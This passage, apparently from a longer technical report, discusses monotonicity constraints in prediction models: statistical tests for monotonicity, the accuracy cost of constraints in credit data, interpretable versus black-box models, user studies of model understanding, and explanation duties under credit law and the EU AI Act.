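A clear rise in a constrained model is weaker evidence of a positive effect than it looks. If a feature has no effect, noise alone makes an unconstrained coefficient positive about half the time, and the constraint leaves those positive estimates alone while setting the negative ones to zero. The developer learns more by also training the model without the constraint. A constraint with the wrong sign will often lower accuracy, but a drop in accuracy doesn't always mean the sign is wrong. In the pneumonia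 data, the medically sensible constraint on asthma would lower the measured accuracy.

There is still a good case for imposing directions that have support from outside the data. In *Infusing economically motivated structure into machine learning methods*, a Bank of England working paper, Buckmann and Potjagailo (2025) argue that constraints act as informed priors. Constraints keep a flexible model from fitting accidental patterns, which is most useful when data are scarce, as in macroeconomics. They also rule out results that contradict expert knowledge, which experts would not trust. One of the paper's examples is that a model of lung cancer can safely assume that smoking more never lowers the risk.

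Age in the pneumonia model is a similar case. The predicted risk drops for patients over 100, but the data contain very few people older than 95, and the error bars are wide enough to be consistent with constant risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect mild overfitting, though they note that people who live that long may be unusually robust. Caruana later used a monotonicity constraint to remove the drop. The data can hardly settle whether the drop is real, so the developer has to rely on medical judgement to decide whether to keep it.

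The Bank of England paper's main example is a model of British inflation, built from boosted trees, that adds up separate blocks for demand and supply. Unemployment appears in both, but higher unemployment can only lower predicted inflation in the demand block and can only raise it in the supply block. In tests, the model forecast about as well as a random forest and an unconstrained boosted model. Without the constraints, the split between demand and supply missed plausible cycles in demand.

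The forecasts support the model as a forecasting tool, but they can't confirm its split between demand and supply. Subtracting any rising function of unemployment from the demand block and adding it to the supply block would leave every forecast the same, and both blocks would still obey their constraints. Which split the model learns depends on the training procedure. Buckmann and Potjagailo acknowledge that the model remains predictive and does not fully identify the economic causes, and they leave possible biases from the constraints to future research.

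### Testing the data for monotonicity

Statisticians can also test for a direction in the data without relying on a prediction model. Let f(x) be the average outcome among people whose feature has the value x. Chetverikov (2012), in *Testing Regression Monotonicity in Econometric Models*, tests the null hypothesis that f never falls as x increases. This resembles the search for a violating pair, except that f is unknown, so the analyst must work from noisy outcomes.

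The test compares people whose values of x fall within a narrow window. For every pair, it takes the outcome at the lower x minus the outcome at the higher x, then adds up these differences. In its simplest form, three people with x = 1, 2 and 3 and outcomes 5, 3 and 4 contribute 2, 1 and −1, which sum to 2. If f never falls, the sum is zero or negative on average, so a large positive sum is evidence against monotonicity. To judge whether the sum is large, the analyst divides it by its standard deviation. If the noise in each outcome has a standard deviation of 1, the sum's standard deviation is √8, or about 2.8, so the result is 0.7, which could easily be chance.

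The analyst repeats this for many windows and takes the largest result. Narrow windows can pick out a short dip that a wide window would mix with the rising parts around it, while wide windows average out more noise. The largest of many results will often be high by chance, so the threshold has to allow for this. To set it, Chetverikov repeatedly replaces the outcomes with noise of the estimated size, as if f were flat, and records the largest result each time. For a test with a 5% rate of false alarms, the threshold is the value that 5% of these simulations exceed. Among functions that never fall, a flat f gives the most false alarms, because any rise makes the sums smaller. The threshold therefore keeps the rate to at most 5% for all such functions in large samples, but it can be too strict when f mostly rises. Chetverikov's refined versions leave out windows where f is clearly rising,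 which lowers the threshold.

Chetverikov applied the test to drug companies whose patents were about to expire. Under certain conditions, their investment should move in one direction as market size increases, unless they are trying to keep generic competitors out. Chetverikov found weak evidence that investment did not follow this pattern. A linear regression could not have tested this, because a straight line has only one direction whatever the data look like.

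These tests can easily miss a real reversal. In simulations with 50 observations, the test in *Testing monotonicity via local least concave majorants* (2014) detected seven non-monotonic functions in 34% to 90% of runs. It detected some others, which had small dips, in at most 1% of runs. An older test smooths the estimated curve until it rises everywhere and uses the amount of smoothing needed as evidence of a reversal. According to *Decomposition with Monotone B-splines* (2024), critics found that this test works poorly when the true curve has flat or nearly flat stretches.

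A test that finds no violation is therefore only weak evidence that the outcome rises with the feature. Zhao and Kaplan (2025), in *Multiple Testing of a Function's Monotonicity*, get stronger evidence by reversing the hypothesis. The analyst picks a few values of the feature, such as its deciles. For each neighbouring pair, the analyst tests the hypothesis that the average outcome falls or stays level, and rejecting it is strong evidence of a rise between those two values. Nine tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false rejection up to 37% of the time if they were independent, so the method uses a stricter threshold for each test to keep the chance of any false rejection at 5%. The result is a set of intervals over which the average outcome very probably rises from one end to the other. The method does not cover what happens between the chosen values, and how best to choose them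 is an open question.

The reversed test needs a lot of data. If the default rate is 5% in one group of borrowers and 6% in the next, a lender needs about 2,800 borrowers in each group to have a 50% chance of confirming the rise at the 5% significance level, before any correction for multiple tests.

Even a confirmed rise is usually an association in the data, not a causal effect. Chetverikov gives two assumptions under which a causal effect would produce such an association. If more schooling never lowers anyone's wage, and people who get more schooling would have earned at least as much as the others at any given level of schooling, then average wages cannot fall as schooling increases. If average wages do fall somewhere, at least one of the assumptions is false. If they rise throughout, schooling might still have no effect, because people who would have earned more anyway may stay in school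 longer. Chetverikov's test and Zhao and Kaplan's can examine causal relationships only if the analyst has another way to isolate the feature's effect, such as an instrumental variable, which shifts the feature without otherwise influencing the outcome.

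## What interpretable and monotonic models cost in accuracy

A lender may believe that default risk falls with income but hesitate to impose that rule on its model because doing so could make the predictions less accurate. Developers raise the same objection to interpretable models in general. The accuracy lost to a constraint depends mainly on whether its direction is right and how much the predictions depend on the feature.

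### Why a correct direction can reduce error

Even if the true risk never falls as a feature rises, a model trained on limited data will predict falling risk in places because it fits some of the noise. A monotonic constraint excludes only models with such dips, so it does not exclude the true relationship.

An estimated curve over one feature can be made increasing after fitting by sorting its values, so that the lowest estimate goes with the lowest value of the feature. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon proved in 2009 that if the true curve is increasing, the sorted curve is at least as close to it overall as the original was.

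Two points are enough to see why. Let the true risks be f₁ ≤ f₂, and let the estimates a and b be in the wrong order, so that a > b. Swapping them reduces the total squared error by

(a − f₁)² + (b − f₂)² − (b − f₁)² − (a − f₂)² = 2(a − b)(f₂ − f₁),

which is never negative. If the true risks are 0.10 and 0.20 and the estimates are 0.18 and 0.12, the swap cuts the error from 0.0128 to 0.0008. Sorting a longer curve amounts to a series of such swaps. The formula also gives the price of a mistake. If the true risk actually falls, f₂ − f₁ is negative and the swap adds error.

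Boosting libraries impose the direction during training instead of sorting afterwards, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly. An experiment by Garouani and colleagues fits the same reasoning, though it used logical rules instead of monotonicity constraints. They trained a neural network to find the boundaries between the parts of a DNA sequence that cells keep and the parts they discard, using 3,190 sequences and a set of expert rules. Building the rules into the network raised its accuracy from 94.4% to 94.7% when it was trained on 70% of the data, and from 91.6% to 93.0% when it was trained on only 30%. Wrong rules lowered accuracy to 92.4%, even with the larger training set.

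### A ceiling on the cost

A model that ignores income counts as monotonic in income. Kriuk (2026), in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, uses this fact to limit what a constraint can cost. Take all the models a method can produce. Some of them are monotonic in income, and the models that ignore income are among these. The best model in a larger collection is at least as good as the best in a smaller one, so

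lowest error overall ≤ lowest error with the constraint ≤ lowest error without income.

Subtracting the first term from the other two gives

0 ≤ cost of the constraint ≤ cost of dropping income.

The argument works for any measure of accuracy and for a constraint in either direction. With several constrained features, the accuracy lost to the constraints is at most the accuracy lost by dropping all of those features together.

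A monotonic constraint can reduce accuracy as much as removing the feature would. In Kriuk's example, a feature is 0 or 1 equally often, and the outcome is always the opposite of the feature. An unconstrained model makes no mistakes. A model constrained to increase with the feature cannot predict "yes" at 0 and "no" at 1, so even the best such model is wrong half the time, as is the best model without the feature.

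The inequality applies to the best possible models, which training on limited data rarely finds, so a constraint can improve a real model even though it can never improve the best possible one.

The ceiling also affects how to interpret a small loss in accuracy. Kriuk trained boosted trees on 26,681 Eurasian fires to distinguish controlled burns, uncontrolled burns and wildfires. The models used the fire's coordinates and four weather features, and Kriuk constrained only the weather features. The constraints lowered macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights the three categories equally, by only 0.047. When Kriuk left out the coordinates, the same constraints lowered it by 0.347.

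When the model had the coordinates, the constraints seemed to reduce accuracy only a little, because a fire's location is a good guide to its type and the model could do without much of the weather data. Without the coordinates, the constraints removed 82% of the weather features' value, which suggests that the effects of weather in these data are not monotonic. A bad constraint in a lender's model could go unnoticed in the same way. If postcode is a proxy for income, a constraint on income will reduce accuracy only a little even if its direction is wrong.

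Kriuk also checked how large a difference must be to be meaningful. In 318 pairs of nested models, the larger model should never have scored lower than the smaller one, but it sometimes did, by as much as 0.022. When Kriuk tested the models on regions absent from the training data, the constraints lowered the score by 0.018, which is too small to interpret. Kriuk therefore recommends first comparing the full model with one that lacks the features in question. If that gap is within the noise, no experiment on those data can measure how much a constraint lowers the score.

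The unconstrained model was highly accurate, but when a small change in the weather changed its output, the output moved against the textbook direction about 48% of the time.

### Five credit data sets

The most direct evidence for lending comes from *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, which compares boosted trees with and without monotonic constraints on five public data sets, using XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. For each library, both versions use the same training and test cases, the same features and the same set of up to 625 candidate settings. The paper measures the loss as the drop in AUC divided by the unconstrained model's AUC, so a 1% loss from an AUC of 0.80 is a drop of 0.008. It also reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, where higher is worse.

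| Data set | Training cases | Constrained features | AUC loss | Brier score worse by | AUC loss with directions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 21.2% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% | about 3.7% |
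| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.5% |

The middle columns are averages over the three libraries, and the last column is for XGBoost alone. Across the 15 pairs of models, the AUC loss ranged from −0.5% (a small gain) for CatBoost on the German data to 2.9% for LightGBM on the Polish data. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in ten pairs.

On the two largest data sets, the constraints barely reduced accuracy. The Lending Club result is the more convincing of the two because the models were trained on loans issued up to 2015 and tested on loans from 2017 and 2018, which is closer to how a lender would use them.

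The Polish data are the exception. Only about 4.7% of the companies went bankrupt, which gave the models about 350 bankruptcies to learn from. The paper suggests that 41 constraints were too many for a data set of this size. But correct constraints should help most when data are scarce, so some of the constraints may also have had the wrong direction. One requires the predicted risk to rise with the ratio of long-term liabilities to equity. A company whose debts exceed its assets has negative equity and therefore a negative ratio, which counts as safer than any positive ratio under this constraint. The model can still detect such companies, but only from other ratios.

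Some of the Taiwanese constraints are doubtful too. One makes the predicted risk rise with the borrower's credit limit, although lenders tend to give higher limits to people they consider safe. Another applies to marital status, which has no natural order. Better constraints might have reduced the 1.1% loss.

Reversing the constraints tests whether the models needed the constrained features at all. On average, reversing every constraint lowered XGBoost's AUC by 8.6%, compared with 0.9% for the intended directions. By Kriuk's inequality, a wrong constraint lowers AUC by at most as much as dropping the features would. Dropping the six constrained features in Give Me Some Credit must therefore lower AUC by roughly 21% or more, yet the intended constraints lowered it by only 0.2%. This is good evidence that those features matter and that most are related to the outcome in the expected directions.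 On the Polish data, the intended constraints lowered AUC by more than half as much as the reversed ones. The paper recommends reconsidering the constraints when the two losses are this close.

The paper tests its models on a single split of each of five public data sets, so its intervals don't reflect how much the results would change with different training cases. The paper covers only boosted trees, and constraints may affect the accuracy of neural networks differently.

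### Whether interpretable models have to be less accurate

Constrained boosted trees are still black boxes. Models with readable directions give up more flexibility, and researchers disagree about how much accuracy this costs.

The largest recent comparison, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), does not show how much accuracy interpretable models lose, because it included no black box to compare them with. It tested sixteen interpretable methods, nine for predicting numbers and seven for yes-or-no outcomes, on 216 real data sets. For predicting numbers, explainable boosting machines ranked first, followed by a method that searches for a short formula, and plain linear models were in the lowest group. For yes-or-no outcomes, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead, and apart from one weak method the rest were too close to rank. Billa and colleagues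 could not predict from a data set's characteristics which classifier would do best, so they advise developers to try several.

For a lender, a curve per feature can therefore be much more accurate than a straight line when the target is an amount, such as the loss on a loan. When the target is default, logistic regression may do nearly as well. The additive models in the comparison had at most two terms that combine features, so the direction of most features' effects would be easy to read. Other methods on the list don't show these directions. For example, k-nearest neighbours predicts from the most similar past cases, which a person can look up, but it has no curve or coefficient for any feature.

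Rudin bases her argument that interpretable models need not be less accurate on the Rashomon set, the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. If a yes-or-no model decides 1% of cases differently from the most accurate model, it can be at most one percentage point less accurate. A simple model that differs in no more than 1% of cases therefore counts as nearly the best. One that differs in more cases may also count if the two models make different mistakes.

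Noise makes the set of models with near-best accuracy larger. If two applicants have identical records and only one repays, no model can predict both outcomes correctly. Complicated models then gain little from fitting fine detail, so the set is more likely to include a simple model.

The argument makes it likely, but not certain, that an accurate simple model exists, and that model may not be monotonic in each feature. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the outcome is "yes" exactly when they have the same sign. A simple decision tree with four leaves is always right, but an additive model with a cut-off, or any model that is monotonic in x₁, can be right in at most 75% of cases. Every accurate model has to reverse the direction of x₁'s effect when x₂ changes sign, because raising x₁ can change the outcome from "no" to "yes" when x₂ is positive and from "yes" to "no"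 when x₂ is negative.

Garouani and colleagues summarise two studies, one on each side of the dispute over whether interpretable models are less accurate. Johansson and colleagues (2011) compared models on 16 classification tasks from drug research. The best opaque method, random forests, beat the best interpretable one by an average of less than five percentage points in accuracy and less than 0.1 in AUC, which Garouani and colleagues call a limited penalty. Bell and colleagues (2022) found no direct trade-off between accuracy and how well people understood the models in public-policy settings.

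These findings are compatible because the accuracy gap depends on the data. In the FICO challenge, an additive model matched gradient boosting, but it would not do so on data with strong interactions.

### Keeping the black box and explaining it

Suppose a black box is slightly more accurate than an additive model. A developer could then keep it and show users the curves that an explanation method produces. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured what such curves are worth. They trained four kinds of black box on 13 public data sets: random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines. They then turned each explanation into a predictor by reading the height of every feature's curve at a case's own values and adding the readings up. For the classification tasks, the average AUCs were:

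| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes | 0.917 |
| Additive model with smooth curves, fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Sum of SHAP curves | 0.895 |
| Sum of partial dependence curves | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |

Replacing the linear model's straight lines with curves gained 0.017, and moving from there to a black box gained another 0.017. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the second gain to interactions between features, which a sum of one-feature curves cannot represent.

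They also prove that if the features are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive summary of a black box. Explaining the black box this way loses the same information as fitting an additive model from the start, but the black box still uses the interactions when it predicts. This seems to favour keeping the black box, since users get similar curves and better predictions.

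The SHAP curves accounted for about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' outputs, and the partial dependence curves for about 70%. The remaining variation may include reversals in the direction of a feature's effect. A user who chooses the black box therefore gains 0.017 in AUC but loses the guarantee of direction that an additive model's curves give.

However, the interactions behind the gain do not necessarily reverse the direction of any feature's effect, and a boosted model with monotonicity constraints can keep many of them. Selbæk and Hammer did not include such a model, and they did not test any of their models for pairs that violate monotonicity. The credit benchmark suggests that a constrained boosted model would often be nearly as accurate as an unconstrained one, though it would still be a black box.

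Their figures may also not apply to lending. They left out data sets that consist mostly of yes-or-no columns, including the German credit data, because a curve over two values is a straight line. An additive model can improve less on a linear one in data sets with many such columns.

### What a difference of 0.01 in AUC means

An AUC of 0.80 means that a random defaulter gets a higher predicted risk than a random non-defaulter 80% of the time. If a constraint lowers the AUC to 0.79, the model misranks one more pair in a hundred. Lenders decide on individual loans, so it helps to translate this difference into loans.

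Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, 500 of whom would default, and refuses the 2,000 with the highest predicted risk. If the scores of defaulters and non-defaulters follow two bell curves of equal width, the lender refuses about 303 of the 500 defaulters with an AUC of 0.80 and about 294 with an AUC of 0.79. The weaker model therefore leads to about nine more defaults among the 8,000 loans and about nine more refusals of people who would have repaid. If each default costs $10,000, the extra defaults cost about $90,000. A large bank would notice that loss but might accept it for a model that passes validation.

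By the same calculation, a larger drop, from 0.80 to 0.70, leads to about 82 more defaults. This drop is at the upper end of what Johansson and colleagues found.

AUC summarises the ranking over all possible cut-offs, so it can hide a loss at the cut-off a lender uses. It also ignores whether the predicted probabilities are accurate, which matters to a bank that uses them to set interest rates or capital. Both problems appear in the Polish data, where the constraints lowered the AUC by only 2.4% but worsened the Brier score by 12.9% and reduced the area under the precision–recall curve by 14% to 16%. This area reflects the share of flagged companies that go bankrupt, so it is more sensitive than AUC to mistakes about a rare outcome.

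Small test sets cannot detect a difference of 0.01. On the 300 test cases of the German data, the 95% interval for XGBoost's relative loss ran from −1.0% to 3.2%, so the constraints might have helped or hurt.

All of these figures also measure accuracy on past records, which can favour the more dangerous model, as the pneumonia data did.

### Images and text

Rudin's claim that interpretable models lose little accuracy is about tabular data with meaningful columns, such as age or income. People did part of the work of finding useful features when they chose what to measure. The credit benchmark and the comparisons by Billa and colleagues and by Selbæk and Hammer also cover only tabular data.

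An image model's input is the brightness of thousands of pixels, and a single pixel has no fixed relation to what the picture shows. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat when light and dark are swapped. What a pixel contributes depends on its neighbours, so almost all the information lies in interactions between pixels. An additive model leaves these interactions out, and a monotonicity constraint on each pixel would forbid many of them. The effect of a word also depends on the words around it, as "good" raises the likely rating of a film in "a good film" but lowers it in "not a good film".

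Rudin argues that interpretable models are also possible for images, and cites a network that compares parts of a picture with stored examples. Such a network can show a doctor which earlier scans a new one resembles. This makes the prediction easier to follow, but it does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction.

A developer can apply a monotonic model to image data by first measuring a feature of the image. For example, one network might estimate the width of a tumour, and a monotonic formula could then convert that width into a risk. The risk would never fall as the estimated width grew. However, the step from pixels to width would remain a black box, and any error in the estimate would carry over to the risk.

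## What users and affected people understand

People may not understand a model even when its form guarantees a direction or makes it visible. "Understanding" also covers several abilities, and a person can have some without the others. Suppose a lender uses the linear score from the first section, 2i − 3d, and approves applicants with at least 100 points. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 10 scores 70, so the lender refuses them.

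| Task | Question | Answer | What a person needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a direction | Does more income raise the score? | Yes | The sign of one coefficient |
| Predict the output | What is the score? | 70 | Every coefficient and every value |
| Answer "what if" | Would an income of 60 be enough? | No, the score would be 90 | One coefficient, the current score and the cut-off |
| Notice an error | Is 70 a sensible score for this person? | It depends on the person | Facts from outside the model |
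| Act on advice | How could the applicant get the loan? | Earn 65, or pay off the debt | The size of each effect, and which change is feasible |

A guarantee that the score never falls as income rises is enough to answer the first question and part of the third, since the applicant can be sure that an income of 60 would not lower the score. The other tasks require knowing more than the direction of the effect, and most experiments on readable models have tested those tasks.

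### Predicting a model and correcting it

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and distance from the subway. For some people the model used all eight, and for others it used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Within each group, some could see the coefficients and others saw only the prediction. The researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded prediction, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

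The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. They practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed its predictions more accurately than the other groups. Apart from a constant, they had only two numbers to remember, $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In a later pilot study, people with this model gave estimates close to its prediction before seeing that prediction, which suggests they had learned the numbers.

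People with the small, visible model said they were slightly more confident in its predictions than people with the hidden eight-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not follow the predictions more closely. On ordinary apartments, people with a model were more accurate than those without one but less accurate than the model alone, so following it more closely would have improved their estimates.

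The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York's prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The main results were the same, except that the difference in stated confidence disappeared. In both experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients were worst at guessing the model's predictions, and their own estimates were the least accurate and the furthest from those predictions. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the rest.

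The last two apartments in each test had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One was invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, almost as much as it added for the entire floor area. People with any model gave higher estimates than people without one, and those who could see the coefficients stayed closest to the inflated prediction. The other apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients made worse estimates of its price too.

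The direction of the bathroom effect was easy to read and sounds right. The model got the size of the effect wrong because it did not account for the number of bedrooms. Someone who knew only that more bathrooms raise the price would have had no reason to doubt the prediction, and a monotonicity constraint on bathrooms would not have fixed the error.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people first estimated every price without knowing that a model existed, then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction. Someone who started at $800,000, saw a prediction of $1.2 million and settled on $1 million had moved half the distance. People with the small visible model moved no further than people with the large hidden one. This time, seeing the coefficients did not make people worse at correcting the model's errors,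 perhaps because they had already looked closely at each apartment.

The fourth experiment had 800 participants and used only the two-feature model. Some participants saw a red message saying that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated predictions, as before, but the coefficients made no significant difference when the message was shown.

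Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. This explanation fits the fourth experiment less obviously, because the model there had only two coefficients and a constant. Before the first experiment, the researchers had also suggested that people may follow a model more readily if they understand how it reaches its answer. The warning message would have weakened either effect, so the experiments show that the problem exists and that a warning helps, but not what causes it.

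The eight-feature model had a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms. The model already counted bedrooms and bathrooms separately, so this coefficient corrected for the overlap. The researchers suspect that some people took it for a mistake and trusted the model less. Participants could see that the coefficient was negative and still be misled, because it applies to comparisons between apartments with the same numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, while most people would compare small apartments with large ones.

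Visible coefficients did help the researchers, who could see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed the unusual apartments to exploit this. A bank's validation team also looks for faults deliberately, so it may benefit from a readable model even if loan officers processing one application after another do not.

### Answering "what if"

An applicant's question is usually closer to "what if I earned more?" than to "what is the formula?". *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) tested both kinds of question on decision trees, logistic regression and small neural networks. The models used two to five made-up, unnamed features, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge.

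Participants first worked out each model's yes-or-no answer for one case. For a tree, they followed the branches of a diagram. For logistic regression, a worksheet told them to multiply each input by its coefficient, add up the results and put the total into a formula. The networks had a similar worksheet with more steps. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer. Participants could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for doing them again. Half of the changes altered the answer, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. These are the results for the 930 people who passed a simple arithmetic check and said they had tried to answer correctly:

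| Model | First answer correct | "What if" correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

For the networks, participants did not do significantly better than guessing on the "what if" task. Some participants needed more than half an hour to work through a network. For trees, accuracy fell as the calculation took more steps.

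The results for logistic regression are the most relevant to monotonicity, because the sign of each coefficient gives a direction that holds for every input. Suppose a participant knows the original answer and uses only the signs. If the change moves the score away from the cut-off, the answer must stay the same. If it moves the score towards the cut-off, the answer may change, and the participant could guess that it does. This rule gets every changed answer right, along with every unchanged answer where the score moved away. If the score moved away in half of the unchanged cases, the rule would be right 75% of the time. Participants were right 62% of the time, though they had the sizes of the coefficients as well as the signs.

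Printing the directions on the page did not ensure that people could use them. Part of the shortfall probably comes from the first task, which more than a third of participants got wrong, so they started from the wrong side of the cut-off. The rest may not have realised that they could use the signs this way.

Trees did best on both questions, although a tree's prediction may not consistently rise or fall with any feature. A person can find the result of a change by following the branches again with the new value. Ease of use and monotonicity are therefore separate advantages. For an applicant who only wants to know the result of one specific change, a small tree may be more useful than a formula in which each feature's direction is certain.

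### Acting on a direction

People who can't predict a model's output can sometimes still influence it by using the directions of its features' effects. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), Arora, Pruthi and colleagues gave 173 people hotel reviews and a model that classified each review as genuine or fake. People are right about 60% of the time on this task, and the models were right almost 90% of the time. Participants guessed the model's answer for each review, then edited the text to make the model less confident without changing the opinion in the review. They saw the effect of each edit immediately. Some participants saw highlighted words during practice, but none did in the test rounds.

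One of the models was a logistic regression on the words in the review, so each word had one coefficient and pushed the score in one direction. Participants who had seen the coefficients guessed the model's answers correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for those who hadn't, a difference well within chance. To predict the model's answer, a reader would have to add up the effects of all the words in a review, which is hard to do by eye.

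Participants did better at editing. With the coefficients highlighted, they lowered the model's confidence by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 8 points for the control group. In the test rounds, after the highlights were removed, the reductions were 8.9 and 5.9 points. Arora and colleagues call the difference in the test rounds significant at the 5% level, but the interval they report for it, −0.2 to 6.0 points, includes zero. Most of the benefit therefore lasted only while people could see the coefficients.

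The other model was BERT, a neural network for text. Highlights from LIME and Integrated Gradients did not help people in the test rounds. The researchers then trained a linear model to imitate BERT and gave participants its 20 strongest words for each answer, along with highlights based on the linear model. In the test rounds, these participants lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points, compared with 9.2 for people without explanations, and changed its answer in 32% of cases rather than 12%. However, they were no better at predicting its answers.

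The list of words is in effect a short list of global directions, such as "this word makes the review look fake". None of these directions was guaranteed to hold, and the imitation agreed with BERT on only 88% of reviews. The list was still the most useful explanation in the study, which is evidence against the strict claim that people need an inherently interpretable model. But participants could try one edit after another and see each result immediately, whereas an applicant might save for two years before finding out that a direction was false.

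### Curves and plots

These three sets of experiments used linear models, trees and text classifiers. No participant saw the curves of an additive model, was told that a direction was guaranteed, or was asked which way a feature moved the output. Applying the results to explainable boosting machines or constrained tree ensembles is therefore an extrapolation. A curve should make a direction easier to see than a table of numbers does, but a reader who wants to predict the output still has to combine all the curves.

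A more basic difficulty is that SHAP plots may not show whether a model's prediction rises or falls as a feature increases. Published authors make this mistake as well as laypeople, since those of the clinical papers quoted earlier took the sign of a SHAP value as this direction. Günther and colleagues expect doctors to also assume that similar patients have similar SHAP values, which can be false. They infer these misreadings from the mathematics and from what a reader would naturally assume. They did not observe doctors, so user studies are needed to find out how often doctors make these mistakes.

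Developers face a related problem when explanation methods disagree, sometimes about the direction of a feature's effect. Rozario and Čevora (2023), in *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for*, describe a study in which most data scientists resolved such conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method. They also report from their consulting work that some clients preferred the explanation to the model, even though it was much less accurate, because it was simpler and confirmed what they already believed. Other clients interpreted the effects in the explanation as causal. These consulting reports are anecdotal, but like the apartment experiments, they suggest that an explanation people find easy to accept can discourage them from questioning it.

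### Legal duties to explain

In the United States, credit laws require lenders to give people specific reasons for refusing them a loan. Barocas and colleagues explain that lenders in practice give up to four. The official sample form includes "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "length of employment". The reasons must be the actual ones, and a lender may not leave out a principal reason.

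The official interpretation suggests two ways to find the reasons for refusing an applicant. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. Suppose people who just pass average 45 points for income and 30 for length of employment, and a refused applicant got 20 and 25. The shortfalls are 25 and 5, so income comes first.

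This method assumes that every factor has its own points, as in an additive model. If the model contains interactions, the lender must first divide the prediction among the features, for example with SHAP values, and the result depends on the attribution method. The relationships don't have to be monotonic. The lender could still calculate a shortfall if the points rose and then fell with length of employment. The notice doesn't have to state a direction either.

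According to the legislative history of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, quoted by Barocas and colleagues, rejected applicants should learn "where and how their credit status is deficient". This is hard to achieve if applicants don't know in which direction a factor affects the decision. A notice that gives only "length of employment" is enough if they can safely assume that longer is better. A monotonicity constraint on the model makes that assumption true, so the same short notice becomes more informative.

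Barocas and colleagues also separate two purposes of an explanation. Some applicants want to know what counted against them, so they can judge whether the refusal was fair. Others want to know what to change. An explanation that recommends the easiest change may hide that the decision depended mainly on something the person can't change, which matters under anti-discrimination law. A statement that higher income never lowers the score serves neither purpose by itself, because it is the same for every applicant.

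The European Union's AI Act contains two relevant duties. One, in Article 13, applies to the provider of a high-risk system, such as a software company. Günther and colleagues explain that the system must be transparent enough for the deployer, such as a bank that uses it, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider's instructions must include the information needed for this.

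Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person affected by a decision ask the deployer of an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when the deployer based the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. EU data protection law separately requires some form of explanation for decisions made entirely by a computer.

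*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including Article 13. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that fall under the product-safety laws in Annex I. Credit assessment is one of the Annex III uses, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. A private lender that puts a system into service before 2 December 2027 is covered only if it significantly changes the design afterwards.

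The amendment did not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act became generally applicable, so the right formally exists already. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify the Annex III uses as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. It is therefore unclear whether a refused applicant can rely on Article 86 before then.

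None of these provisions requires a monotonic model. Under Article 13, a provider could usefully list the directions it has proved, since a deployer who knows them is less likely to misread the output. But a provider could also describe a non-monotonic model accurately. Under Article 86, a guaranteed direction would probably not be enough, because it describes how the model treats everyone and doesn't explain why the model refused a particular person. A bank with a fully monotonic model would still have to explain which features mattered in that person's case.

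### How much to show

When a feature is guaranteed to move a score in only one direction, one sentence can explain this to applicants, such as "A higher income never lowers your score, if nothing else changes." This is true for every applicant, so someone can accept a raise without worrying that the higher income itself will lower their score, though it may not improve the score either.

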